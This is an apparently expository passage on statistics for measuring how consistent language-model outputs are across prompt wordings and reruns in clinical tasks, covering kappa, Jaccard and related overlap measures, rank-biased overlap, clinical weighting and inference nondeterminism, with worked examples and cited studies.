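Murin included a closed vocabulary in the prompts. The discharge summaries came from MIMIC-IV, a research database of hospital records. For each summary, the model answered "yes", "no" or "not documented" for 17 flags, such as shock or living alone. It also chose one or more reasons for admission from 47 tags and named one as the main reason. Murin ran all three prompts on the same 1,500 summaries with both sizes of model.

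For the flags, Murin measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of matching answers, and *p*ₑ is the share expected if each prompt kept its own mix of answers but assigned them to notes at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two prompts each give "not documented" on 90 of 100 notes and "yes" on the other 10, and they agree on 86 notes. The agreement expected by chance is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or only about 0.22. This correction for chance, which the plain Jaccard ratio lacks, matters for Murin's flags because "not documented" is by far the most common answer for most of them.

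The median kappa between prompts was 0.69 for the smaller model and 0.68 for the larger one. After Murin merged "no" with "not documented", the medians rose to 0.81 and 0.91. In a sample of 6,500 notes processed by the smaller model, merging these answers cut disagreements by 68.6%, from 24,523 to 7,688. Only 1.9% of the original disagreements were between "yes" and "no".

Merging answers can remove disagreements but never add any, so the fall alone doesn't prove that the form caused them. The comparison between models is more informative, because the larger model appeared no more stable than the smaller one with three possible answers, but its kappa on a typical flag was 0.10 higher with two. The larger model was more consistent about whether something was present, but not about whether the note denied it or left it out. An evaluator who only needs to know what is present can merge "denied"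 and "left out", but merging them loses the information a doctor would need to tell whether anyone asked about alcohol.

Switching between the larger and smaller models changed the main reason for admission on close to half the notes. Changing the prompt did so on about one in eight notes with the larger model, and on 26 to 32% with the smaller model in the 6,500-note sample. Model size therefore mattered about four times as much as the prompt did with the larger model, but less than twice as much as the prompt did with the smaller one. Many of the disagreements involved catch-all tags such as "other", which have no clear boundary.

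Murin also computed the Jaccard ratio between the full sets of tags for each note and averaged it across notes. The averages appear only in a chart, but Murin reports that the prompts agreed with each other markedly more on the larger model. This average can fall below the rate of agreement on the main tag, although Murin says it cannot because the main tag always belongs to the set. If one prompt gives heart failure and kidney injury, another gives heart failure and infection, and both name heart failure as the main reason, they agree on the main tag but their sets overlap at only 1/3. Differences in the number of tags also limit the ratio. A set of two tags cannot overlap with a set of one at more than 0.50, and the prose prompt produced an average of 1.83 tags per note while the questionnaire produced 1.49.

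Prompts written independently would probably agree less than Murin's did. Before the main tests, Murin had a model rewrite the parts of the questionnaire whose answers systematically differed from those of the other two prompts. This cut the targeted disagreements from 547 to 75. Agreement was just as high on notes not used in the rewriting, which shows that the result holds for new notes but doesn't show that it holds for new prompts.

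### A high score with almost nothing in common

A score that combines several kinds of similarity can hide a lack of shared items. In *Clinical Reasoning Graphs*, Patel (2026) collected 750 explanations from five models that diagnosed 50 published cases under three prompts. GPT-5.4 converted each explanation into a graph linking findings to the diagnoses they supported or opposed. Patel wanted to know whether models reason similarly about similar illnesses, so the study compares different patients rather than variants of one case.

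Under the prompt that asked for structured reflection, graphs for clinically similar cases had an average composite similarity of 0.456, but the Jaccard ratio was only 0.004 for their diagnoses and 0.002 for their findings. In the composite, the pattern of links scored 0.875 with a weight of 35%, and the proportion of links that distinguished between diagnoses scored 0.976 with a weight of 10%. Together these contributed about 0.40. Another 0.05 came from descriptors such as "acute-onset". About half the pairs had no descriptors in either graph, and the formula scored two empty sets as identical. Shared diagnoses and findings contributed less than 0.002.

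When Patel shuffled the labels at random, the composite was 0.466, slightly higher than for the real graphs. Different patients should have different findings, so the low overlap in content is not evidence of unstable outputs. But the same formula could make two variants of one case look moderately similar even with no diagnosis in common. A stability test should report item overlap separately and state how it scores empty sets.

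### Disagreement added by the extractor

Patel, a physician, also checked 30 extracted graphs against their source texts, judging 98.4% of the links correct and finding 94.8% of the important relationships present. But when GPT-5.4 extracted the same explanation twice, the average overlap in content was only 0.43 across ten explanations. When Claude Opus 4.7 did the second extraction, the overlap was 0.125 across 20 explanations.

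This measure averages the overlap for findings, diagnoses and descriptors. It scores two empty sets as 0, which lowers the average. But even if the descriptor overlap were always 0, the average for findings and diagnoses would be only 0.65 with the same extractor and 0.19 with a different one.

An extractor can be accurate without being repeatable. A physician would accept both "fever" and "febrile to 39°C" as faithful to the text, but a program that compares labels counts them as different. Omissions also reduce overlap. If an extractor finds each item 95% of the time, independently on each pass, two passes over the same long list overlap at about 0.95² / (1 − 0.05²), or 0.90.

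The evaluator can measure this disagreement by extracting the items twice from each output in a sample and computing the overlap between the two passes. The average overlap is roughly what a model whose outputs never changed would score. If it is 0.90, an overlap of 0.85 between prompt variants leaves little instability to attribute to the model. Repeating the test with a different extractor shows how much the result depends on the extractor. A clinician should also check a sample of both the matches and the non-matches, because missed synonyms appear only among the non-matches. Saving the first extraction and reusing it whenever the same text recurs makes the procedure repeatable, but two texts that differ by one unimportant word may still yield different items.

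Models that judge outputs need similar checks. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) generated questions from invented mental health patients and had three models answer them. Three models then judged whether each answer advised managing at home, seeking care, or getting a test or referral. The average kappa between judges was 0.118, far below the 0.60 that Liu and colleagues cite as a minimum for strong agreement among human annotators.

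Raw agreement would have hidden part of the problem. On tests and referrals, each pair of judges agreed on 96 to 98% of answers, but two of the three kappas were zero because nearly every verdict was "no". A judge that always gives the same verdict has a kappa of zero with any judge whose verdicts vary, since chance accounts for all their agreement. One judge, a Llama model, came close to this, deciding that almost every answer advised both managing at home and seeking care. The other two, OLMo and Qwen, reached a kappa of 0.48 on managing at home and 0.375 on tests and referrals. The average kappa of 0.118 therefore reflects both one nearly uninformative judge and disagreement between the other two.

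That disagreement was large enough to reverse a finding. On one set of answers, OLMo detected more advice to seek care when the patient's message lacked detail, while Qwen detected less, and both differences were statistically significant. Liu and colleagues recommend using several judges and reporting how closely they agree.

The judges in this study had only 7 to 13 billion parameters, and they had to decide what an answer advises, which is harder than deciding whether two phrases name the same disease. A larger model will probably do better at matching diagnoses. The evaluator can check by having two judges label the same pairs of items as "same" or "different" and computing kappa. The sample should include plenty of close pairs, such as "heart attack" and "acute coronary syndrome", because any two judges will agree on easy pairs such as "heart attack" and "broken wrist".

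## Overlap ratios and how to compute them

Once each output is a set of matched items, an evaluator can work out the overlap by hand. Suppose a model answers three prompt variants about one patient with chest pain:

- A: acute coronary syndrome, pulmonary embolism, reflux, costochondritis, panic attack
- B: acute coronary syndrome, pulmonary embolism, reflux, pericarditis, aortic dissection
- C: acute coronary syndrome, pulmonary embolism, aortic dissection

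Costochondritis is inflammation where the ribs meet the breastbone, and pericarditis is inflammation of the sac around the heart.

### Comparing two sets

A and B share three diagnoses and contain seven distinct diagnoses in total, so their Jaccard ratio, J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, is 3/7, or about 0.43. Paul Jaccard proposed the measure for studying the distribution of alpine plants, according to *A Guide to Similarity Measures* (2024).

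The Dice coefficient divides the shared items by the average size of the two sets:

D = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

The Dice coefficient for A and B is 6/10, or 0.60. When one set is a reference answer, it equals the F1 score that machine-learning researchers use to measure accuracy.

The overlap coefficient divides the shared items by the size of the smaller set:

O = |A ∩ B| / min(|A|, |B|)

| Pair | Shared items | Items in either set | Jaccard | Dice | Overlap coefficient |
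|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 | 7 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| A and C | 2 | 6 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| B and C | 3 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Mean | | | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.76 |

The same three outputs score 0.45, 0.62 or 0.76, so a report that gives "overlap" without naming the formula is hard to interpret.

Jaccard and Dice contain the same information about a single pair, because D = 2J / (1 + J), so they always rank pairs in the same order. The formula does not work on averages, however. Applying it to the mean Jaccard ratio of 0.454 gives 0.624, while the true mean of the Dice coefficients is 0.617. The difference is small here, but the two averages can rank models differently. Suppose one model gives identical lists on one case and completely different lists on another, while a second model has a Jaccard ratio of 3/7 on both. The first model has the higher mean Jaccard ratio (0.50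 against 0.43), and the second has the higher mean Dice coefficient (0.60 against 0.50).

The overlap coefficient can rank even single pairs differently. It puts A and C above A and B, because C is short and two of its three diagnoses are in A. It also gives a perfect score when a list with one diagnosis is compared with a list of twenty that includes it. This makes it a poor main measure, but alongside the Jaccard ratio it helps show when one list is just a shorter version of another. *Stable Feature Selection for Biomarker Discovery* (2010) describes several other formulas, including the Ochiai index, which is the geometric mean of the share of each set that appears in the other. The paper cites evidence that this index performs much like Jaccard and Dice.

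With short lists, the Jaccard ratio moves in large steps. Two lists of five can score only 0, 0.11, 0.25, 0.43, 0.67 or 1, so replacing one diagnosis in one of two identical lists lowers the score from 1 to 0.67. Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, illustrate the ratio with four shared diagnoses out of five, or 0.80, but two full lists of five that share four diagnoses score 0.67.

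Their results show why the size of the steps matters. Clinicians wrote 50 cases in which the patient's sex should not affect the initial diagnosis, and four models, all since superseded, listed five diagnoses for a male and a female version of each. The researchers ran every version ten times and combined the ten lists into one by median rank. At a middle setting for randomness, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the two sexes different sets of diagnoses in 58% of cases, yet the mean Jaccard ratio was 0.78. The other 42% of cases scored 1, so the differing pairs averaged about 0.62, close to the 0.67 for a single replacement. If no pair differed by more than two diagnoses, about four in five of them differed by just one. Readers need both figures to see that more than half the pairs differed, mostly by one diagnosis. Neither figure separates the effect of sex from run-to-run variation.

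### Combining the pairs

The mean pairwise overlap for this patient is (0.43 + 0.33 + 0.60) / 3, or 0.45. With *k* outputs there are *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs, so ten variants produce 45 pairs.

Another option is to divide the number of items common to all the sets by the number that appear in at least one. All three lists contain coronary syndrome and embolism, and together they contain seven different diagnoses, so this ratio is 2/7, or 0.29.

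Adding a variant can never raise the common share, because a new list cannot increase the numerator (the number of items found in every list) or reduce the denominator (the number of distinct items across all lists). An item missing from an earlier list still isn't common to all of them. If a fourth variant produces an exact copy of B, the mean pairwise overlap rises from 0.45 to 0.57 while the common share stays at 0.29. If the fourth output contains only reflux and panic attack, the mean falls to 0.32 and the common share falls to zero, where it will stay however many variants are added.

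The common share, like the worst-case measure that Alkaeed and colleagues used, is therefore comparable only between tests with the same number of variants. Computing it is still useful because it identifies the diagnoses that appear under every wording. Counting how many outputs include each diagnosis is more informative still. Coronary syndrome and embolism appear in all three outputs, reflux and dissection in two, and costochondritis, panic attack and pericarditis in one each. These counts show that dissection, one of the most dangerous diagnoses on the list, depended on the wording, which an average would not show.

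For a whole test, the evaluator usually computes the mean pairwise overlap for each case and then averages across cases. Dividing the total number of shared items across all pairs by the total size of their unions gives a slightly different answer, 8/18 or 0.44 for this patient, because pairs with long lists count more. Across many cases, a few complicated patients would dominate a result computed that way.

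### The effect of list length

Two sets of different sizes cannot reach a Jaccard ratio of 1. The ratio is highest when the larger set contains all of the smaller one, and it then equals the smaller size divided by the larger. For sets of three and five items, the maximum is 3/5, or 0.60.

B and C reach that ceiling. Every diagnosis in C is also in B, so the entire loss of 0.40 comes from C being shorter. A and C have the same ceiling but score only 0.33, because dissection is in C but not in A. A and B are the same length, so they score 0.43 rather than 1.00 only because they contain different diagnoses. The Dice coefficient also has a ceiling, which is 0.75 for sets of three and five. The overlap coefficient can reach 1.00 whatever the sizes of the sets, and it does so for B and C.

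What the shorter list leaves out determines whether it is a problem. C omits reflux and pericarditis, which an emergency doctor might not need on the list. A model that instead dropped embolism and dissection from B would also score 0.60.

Some prompt variants are likely to change the length of the list. A request for brevity does so explicitly, but other instructions can too. *Green Shielding* (2026) tried to get models to name more of the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss by telling them to consider such possibilities. The models did name more, but their lists consistently became much longer. Comparing those lists with the originals would give a low Jaccard ratio even if the model had kept every diagnosis it gave before.

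An evaluator can remove the ceiling that unequal list lengths put on overlap by asking for a fixed number of items, as Tsintsiper and colleagues did. The drawback is that a model with three serious candidates, if asked for five, has to add two weaker ones, which are probably the entries most likely to change with the wording. Leaving the length free keeps the task realistic, but the evaluator should then report the typical list length for each variant next to the overlap, so that readers can tell whether a low overlap reflects shorter lists or different items.

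### Overlap by chance

Even sets drawn at random overlap somewhat, and large sets overlap more. Suppose there are 20 possible diagnoses and two outputs each list five of them at random. Each item in the second set has a 5/20 chance of being in the first, so the sets share 1.25 items on average, and their mean Jaccard ratio is 0.15. If each output lists 15 of the 20, the sets share 11.25 items on average, and the mean ratio is 0.60. Two sets of this size cannot score below 0.50, because each omits only five diagnoses, so they share at least ten. Random lists of 15 would therefore match the score of B and C on average.

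Researchers met this problem in feature selection, the task of choosing which measured variables a predictive model should use. An unstable method chooses different variables each time it sees slightly different data. Kuncheva (2007), in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, proposed a corrected index for two sets of the same size:

I = (*r* − *k*²/*n*) / (*k* − *k*²/*n*)

Here *r* is the number of shared items, *k* is the size of each set, *n* is the number of possible items, and *k*²/*n* is the overlap expected by chance. The index is the observed overlap beyond chance divided by the largest possible overlap beyond chance, following the same reasoning as Cohen's kappa. Identical sets score 1, and random sets score 0 on average.

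Correcting for chance can separate results that have the same Jaccard ratio. Two sets of five that share four items have a ratio of 4/6, and two sets of 15 that share 12 have a ratio of 12/18, so both pairs score 0.67. With 20 possible items, Kuncheva's index is 0.73 for the sets of five and 0.20 for the sets of 15. Kuncheva showed the effect of chance with ten random orderings of the variables. As the sets grew, the Jaccard ratio rose, while the corrected index stayed near zero.

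Kuncheva's index gives A and B a score of 0.47 if 20 diagnoses are possible. It cannot compare either of them with C, because the sets must be the same size. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, removed that restriction. They began with five properties that a stability measure should have:

- It works for sets of any size.
- It falls as the choice of each item becomes more variable.
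- Its limits do not depend on the number of items.
- It reaches its maximum only when all the sets are identical, and always does so then.
- Its expected value for random sets is constant.

None of the 15 existing measures they examined had all five. Jaccard, Dice and Ochiai lacked only the last.

Their own measure looks at each item in turn instead of each pair of sets. If a share *p* of the *M* outputs contain an item, the variance for that item is *s*² = *M*/(*M* − 1) × *p*(1 − *p*). This is zero when every output contains the item or none does, and largest when half of them do. The measure compares the total variance with the total expected from random sets of the same sizes:

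Φ = 1 − (Σ*s*² / *d*) / ((*k̄*/*d*)(1 − *k̄*/*d*))

The sum runs over all *d* possible items, and *k̄* is the average set size. For A, B and C, the average size is 13/3. Coronary syndrome and embolism have no variance because all three outputs contain them. Each of the other five diagnoses appears in one or two outputs, so each has a variance of 3/2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 1/3, and the total is 5/3. With 20 possible diagnoses, the observed average variance is 0.083 and the expected one is 0.170, so Φ is 0.51.

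When all the sets are the same size, Φ equals the average of Kuncheva's index over all pairs. It also equals Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement among several raters, if we treat each output as a rater who answers yes or no for every possible item. Nogueira and colleagues use that connection to derive confidence intervals.

### Why open vocabularies resist the correction

Both formulas require the number of possible items. In feature selection this is known, because the dataset has a fixed number of variables. Murin's 47 tags for the reason for admission would work equally well. But a model that writes diagnoses in its own words has no fixed list to choose from, and the result depends heavily on the number that the evaluator assumes:

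| Possible diagnoses | Φ for A, B and C |
|---|---|
| 7 (only those named) | −0.01 |
| 20 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.60 |
| No limit | 0.62 |

Nogueira and colleagues borrow a scale on which values below 0.40 are poor and values from 0.40 to 0.75 are intermediate to good. The score for the three outputs rises from no better than chance to intermediate or good, even though none of the diagnoses change.

Counting only the diagnoses that at least one output named makes the correction too large, because it ignores the diagnoses that every output left out. The count also grows as new variants add new diagnoses. Using a whole medical classification, which has thousands of entries, makes the correction negligible. As the number of possible diagnoses grows without limit, Φ approaches the average number of shared items divided by the average list length, here 8/3 divided by 13/3.

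Even with a well-chosen total, a corrected score would still wrongly assume that every item is equally likely to be drawn. Some diagnoses appear on almost every list for chest pain, so two outputs can overlap substantially because both respond to the words "chest pain", even if they ignore everything else about the patient. A more useful baseline for open lists is the overlap between outputs for different patients with the same complaint. If those outputs overlap at 0.40, a score of 0.45 between variants for one patient suggests that most of the agreement comes from the complaint. For open lists, it is therefore better to report the plain Jaccard ratio with this baseline than a corrected score based on an invented total.

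### Empty sets

If both outputs are empty, the Jaccard ratio is 0/0, which is undefined. This case is common in tasks where "nothing to report" is a valid answer, such as listing drug interactions for a patient who takes one medicine.

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models give in to a user's pressure and whether they acknowledge the user's feelings appropriately. Human annotators and model judges list the rules that the tested model broke in each conversation, and the list is empty if the conversation passes. The paper reports results under two conventions for handling pairs of empty lists. The first counts them as full agreement, with a score of 1, and the second drops them from the average. The paper uses the first as its main measure, because recognising that the model broke no rules is part of the judge's task, and treats the second as a stricter check.

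Mean overlap can change greatly depending on whether pairs of empty lists are scored as 1 or left out. On the held-out conversations, the rules about feelings cited by the judge GLM-5.3-Flash had a mean overlap of 0.705 with those cited by the human annotator when empty pairs were included, and 0.278 when they were not, which implies that both lists were empty for about 59% of the conversations. The higher score is therefore mostly due to how often the judge and the annotator agreed that nothing was wrong. When at least one of them found a fault, they seldom cited the same rules.

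When only one of the two sets is empty, the overlap is 0 under both conventions, however minor the fault recorded in the other. This helps explain why the strict overlap among human annotators for the rules about giving in to pressure was only 0.229, but 0.828 among pairs who had given the conversation the same severity score. Much of their disagreement was about how serious the fault was, or whether there was one at all, and less about which rule it broke. Pulipaka and colleagues also note that a single difference lowers the ratio sharply when the sets are small. For example, two people who agree on the main fault score 0.50 if one of them adds a second.

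For a stability test, the evaluator can report three figures: how often both outputs were empty, how often only one was, and the mean overlap when neither was. The evaluator should not count a refusal or a failed extraction as an empty set, because declining to answer is different from reporting that the patient has nothing wrong.

### Ranked lists

The Jaccard ratio ignores order. If the three diagnoses that A and B share came last on both lists instead of first, the ratio would still be 0.43, but a doctor who read only the top two entries on each list would find no diagnoses in common.

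Measures of order alone have the opposite weakness. Tsintsiper and colleagues used Kendall's tau-b, which compares the order of the diagnoses that both lists contain and ignores any that appear on only one. A and B would score a perfect 1 on it. Across the models, it ranged from 0.85 to 0.91 at the least random setting they tested. They also counted how many ranks held exactly the same diagnosis, which is too strict. If one output adds dissection at the top and moves everything else down a place, no rank matches, even though the lists share four diagnoses out of five.

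Rank-biased overlap combines membership and order. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, designed it for rankings that share only some of their items, such as results from two search engines. It works in three steps:

1. At each depth *d*, count the items that appear in the top *d* of both lists and divide by *d*. This is the agreement at that depth.
2. Multiply the agreement by a weight, (1 − *p*)*p*^(*d* − 1), which shrinks with depth.
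3. Add up the results.

The number *p*, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights shrink. For A and B in the order given above, the agreement is 1 at the first three depths, then 3/4, then 3/5. The lists end at depth five, so the usual estimate assumes the last agreement, 3/5, holds at every greater depth. With *p* = 0.8, the score is 0.81. If the three shared diagnoses came last, the agreements would be 0, 0, 1/3, 1/2 and 3/5, and the score would be 0.34.

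Without that last assumption, the scale is misleading. The formula in *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) sums only to the end of the list, with *p* = 0.8. It gives two identical lists of five a score of only 0.67, because a third of the weight belongs to depths beyond the end of the lists. An evaluator can catch this by checking that a list compared with itself scores 1.

The choice of *p* is partly arbitrary. *Semantic Stability in Social Tagging Streams* (2013) reports that *p* = 0.9 puts 86% of the weight on the first ten items, while *p* = 0.5 puts 88.6% on the first two. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) set *p* so that about 86% of the weight fell on the first five, which corresponds to a *p* of about 0.8. That value is reasonable for lists of five diagnoses, though an evaluator who expects doctors to read only the top two could justify a lower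 one.

Some outputs rank their diagnoses only loosely, for example under "likely" and "less likely", which leaves ties. Breaking the ties alphabetically inflates the score, because the tied items then come in the same order on both lists. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, found this with search results, where the software broke ties by document label. Switching from labels to random order changed the score enough to show at the usual two decimal places in 10% of comparisons between real search results and 66% of those between simulated rankings. Random order avoids the inflation but adds noise, so they give a formula for the average score over all possible orders. If three diagnoses are tied for places four to six, each counts as one third present at depth four, two thirds at depth five and fully present at depth six. They also provide a version for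 comparisons in which neither list is the reference, as in a stability test.

Comparing rankings assumes that order means the same thing in every output. A model may rank by likelihood under one wording and by danger under another, which would lower the rank-biased overlap even if its assessment of the patient had not changed. The prompt should specify how to order the list, or the evaluator should treat the lists as sets.

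### Weighting items by clinical importance

The plain Jaccard ratio treats all items as equally important, as *A Review for Weighted MinHash Algorithms* (2018) points out. Dropping either dissection or reflux from B gives a ratio of 4/5 with the original, although dissection is far more dangerous to miss.

A weighted version gives each item a number and adds up the numbers instead of counting the items:

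J*w* = Σ min(*w*₁, *w*₂) / Σ max(*w*₁, *w*₂)

Here *w*₁ and *w*₂ are an item's weights in the two sets, with a weight of zero if the item is absent. *STRAPSim* (2025) uses this formula to compare investment portfolios, where the weight is the share of money in each holding. For diagnoses, the weight could be the probability the model gives each one, or a fixed value for clinical importance. With fixed values, the formula divides the total weight of the shared items by the total weight of all the items.

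If coronary syndrome, embolism and dissection each have a weight of 5 and everything else has a weight of 1, B has a total weight of 17. Dropping dissection lowers the score to 12/17, or 0.71, while dropping reflux lowers it only to 16/17, or 0.94.

However, the weights penalize a dangerous omission less than they seem to. Raising the weight of the dangerous diagnoses from 5 to 1,000 would lower the score for losing dissection only from 0.71 to 0.67, because B would still have kept two of its three dangerous diagnoses. For the original three outputs, the weights raise the mean pairwise overlap from 0.45 to 0.67, so an evaluator who added them to expose a dangerous omission would get a more reassuring number. The overlap rises because coronary syndrome and embolism appear every time, and their large weights outweigh the loss of dissection from A.

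Researchers who score clinical answers for accuracy have had the same problem. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes work by Ismail and colleagues in which models covered low-stakes criteria well but often omitted safety-critical actions, such as sending the patient to emergency care. It concludes that such an omission should cap the whole score, however many minor criteria the answer meets. Similarly, under the scoring guide in *ClinDEF* (2025), a list of diagnoses can earn ten points but gets zero if it leaves out the most dangerous possibility for the symptoms, such as bleeding around the brain in a patient with a headache.

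A stability test can follow the same principle without weights by computing the overlap again on the dangerous diagnoses alone. A contains two of them, and B and C contain the same three, so the ratio is 0.67 for A and B, 0.67 for A and C, and 1.00 for B and C. The evaluator can also report how many variants named each dangerous diagnosis, such as two out of three for dissection.

Somebody still has to decide which diagnoses are dangerous, and clinicians do not fully agree. In *Green Shielding*, two clinicians reviewed reference lists of diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. For 28 of 50 questions, at least one of them found the list incomplete. The decision also depends on the setting, so evaluators should make it, along with the choice of level of detail, before seeing any scores.

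A model that named every dangerous diagnosis for every patient would also have an overlap of 1.00 on those diagnoses, so a report should give this overlap next to the number of dangerous diagnoses the model names per patient. Li and colleagues looked separately at six time-critical diagnoses in their emergency-department benchmark. A clinician found 78% of those in the records, and 44% of the clinician's warnings were correct. Claude found 85%, but it raised a warning for 46 of 200 randomly chosen patients, although only 14 had such a diagnosis in their records. Some of the extra warnings may have been sensible precautions, since the records contain only what doctors later confirmed.

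## Separating the prompt's effect from run-to-run variation

To separate the effect of a prompt's wording from run-to-run variation, the evaluator has to rerun each prompt unchanged and measure how much the outputs differ. If outputs for two prompt variants overlap at 0.58 and outputs for the same prompt overlap at 0.62, the wording explains very little of the difference, even though an overlap of 0.58 alone would seem to show that wording matters.

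### Why identical requests give different outputs

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw picks an unlikely token. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so in theory the same prompt always produces the same text.

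In practice it often doesn't, as Carandang and colleagues found with clinical notes. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the problem to rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

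A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which the server adds numbers. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so other people's requests can alter the last digits of the model's calculations. When two tokens are almost equally probable, that is enough to change which one is more probable. Every later token depends on the text so far, so one changed token can lead to a different answer. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the problem is especially severe in reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer.

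*The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the random seed makes the random draws repeatable but doesn't remove the rounding problem. Engineers can remove it by making the order of additions independent of the batch. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that this produced 1,000 identical outputs from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, but reduced the amount of text the server could process by about 61.5%. In a later version, the reduction was about 34%.

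Evaluators who use a company's server can't make that change, and they may not be able to set the temperature either. According to Nette's *Options and Reasoning Effort*, part of a software library's manual, the newest Claude models and OpenAI's models from GPT-5.1 onward reject requests that set a temperature, while Gemini silently ignores the setting.

### Subtracting the baseline

The prompt effect is the average of the two run-to-run baselines minus the overlap between the variants:

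*P* = ½(*s*AA + *s*BB) − *s*AB

*s*AA is the mean overlap between reruns of prompt A, *s*BB is the same for prompt B, and *s*AB is the mean overlap between an output for A and an output for B. Suppose *s*AA is 0.64, *s*BB is 0.60, and *s*AB is 0.58. The two rerun overlaps average 0.62, so the prompt effect is 0.62 − 0.58 = 0.04. Without the reruns, an evaluator might have attributed the whole 0.42 shortfall from perfect overlap to the wording.

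Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026), in *Ask Again*, used this formula to compare search engines that answer questions in prose, and called the result the engine penalty. A penalty of zero means that switching engines changes the answer no more than asking the same engine again.

The formula needs both baselines because a change of wording can make a model more or less consistent. Suppose a model gives either a list of heart diseases or a list of lung diseases for one patient, and no disease is on both lists. Under prompt A it gives each list half the time, so reruns of A overlap at 0.50 on average. Under prompt B it always gives the heart list, so reruns of B overlap at 1.00. Outputs for A and B match half the time, so they overlap at 0.50 on average. An evaluator who used only A's baseline would report an effect of 0.50 − 0.50 = 0, even though prompt B eliminated the lung diseases.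 The average of both baselines is 0.75, which gives an effect of 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25.

Each baseline should cover only pairs of different reruns. An output compared with itself always scores 1, so if there are three reruns and each pair overlaps at 0.60, averaging the full three-by-three grid would raise the baseline to 0.73. The evaluator should also run the variants in random order. If all the reruns of A come first, a change to the server or the model partway through could look like an effect of the wording.

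The Jaccard version of *P* can't be negative with unlimited reruns, but it can fall below zero by chance when there are only a few. Replacing those negative values with zero would inflate the average across cases.

### A study with 50 reruns per question

In July 2026, Busch-Geertsema and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity 200 questions that call for a list. They sent each question to each engine 50 times from Germany and 50 times from the United States, collecting 60,000 responses. A language model extracted the lists and merged synonyms. Two annotators checked 180 of the lists and found errors in 1.1%.

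Two answers to the same question from the same engine had a mean Jaccard ratio of 0.60, and 32% of pairs named a different first item. Among pairs whose lists contained the same items, 8.1% put a different one first. Switching engines lowered the mean Jaccard ratio by a further 0.17. Switching countries had much less effect, at most 0.04 on any engine by rank-biased overlap, which gives more weight to the top of the list.

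One question was to name three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka. ChatGPT and Gemini put Kambala first in every answer, while Perplexity always named the same three sports, none of them Kambala. Rerunning only one of these engines would have suggested that the answer was settled.

Differences between the 200 questions accounted for 69% of the variation in answer stability, compared with 3% for topics and 1.2% for engines. Chance alone would have given the questions about 17%, because each had only six combinations of engine and country. Topic, language, source and other recorded features explained only about a fifth of the differences between questions. In a clinical test the questions correspond to cases, so an evaluator can't safely use another patient's baseline, even if that patient has a similar complaint.

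Answers were more stable for questions the researchers wrote than for questions from two existing collections. The difference in rank-biased overlap was 0.13 to 0.15 after adjustment for other features. Cases that evaluators invent may likewise make a clinical model look more stable than real records would.

The figure of 0.60 is not a standard baseline for language models, because these engines can search the web before answering and the study can't separate changes in the search results from changes in the model's writing. The researchers also didn't vary the wording of the prompts, so their results show how much answers can vary between runs but not how much wording affects them.

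### How many reruns are needed

The formula requires at least two reruns of each variant. How many more depends on whether the evaluator wants a result for one patient or an average over many.

For a single case, the baseline is hard to measure precisely. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues drew small samples from their 50 runs and compared each sample's rank-biased overlap with the value from all the runs. One estimate in ten was off by more than the amount shown here:

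| Reruns | Error exceeded by one estimate in ten |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.18 to 0.20 |
| 8 | 0.13 to 0.15 |
| 15 | 0.09 to 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.07 to 0.08 |
| 40 | about 0.06 |

Even 40 reruns would therefore be too few to reliably detect a prompt effect of 0.04 for one patient. But if the errors are independent, they largely cancel in an average over many cases, so an error of 0.19 in each case shrinks to about 0.01 in the average of 400. An evaluator with a limited budget who wants to measure the average effect should usually run more cases with a few reruns each.

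To test a single case, the evaluator can pool the outputs for A and B, repeatedly divide them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and compute *P* for each division. If few of the random divisions give a value as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues checked their country comparisons this way. Three reruns of each variant allow only ten different divisions, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.10. Four reruns of each allow 35 divisions and lower the smallest p-value to about 0.03, so the evaluator needs at least four to get a result below the usual threshold of 0.05.

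Finding the item that most often comes first can take even more reruns. When the top two candidates were at least 40 percentage points apart, eight runs were almost always enough to identify the leader. When they were within 10 points, eight runs were enough 51% of the time, and 25 runs only 60%. When two diagnoses are this close, the evaluator should report how often each came first rather than name a winner.

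### How a noisy model can hide a prompt effect

A model whose answers already vary has less room to show an effect. Take the model that gives either a heart list or a lung list, and suppose it gives the heart list with probability *p* under prompt A and *q* under prompt B. The formula then simplifies to

*P* = (*p* − *q*)²

If the model always gives the heart list under A and never under B, the effect is 1. If the wording raises the probability of the heart list from 50% to 70%, the effect is only 0.2² = 0.04, even though one patient in five would get a completely different list because of the wording. If the model starts at 50%, the effect can't exceed 0.5² = 0.25.

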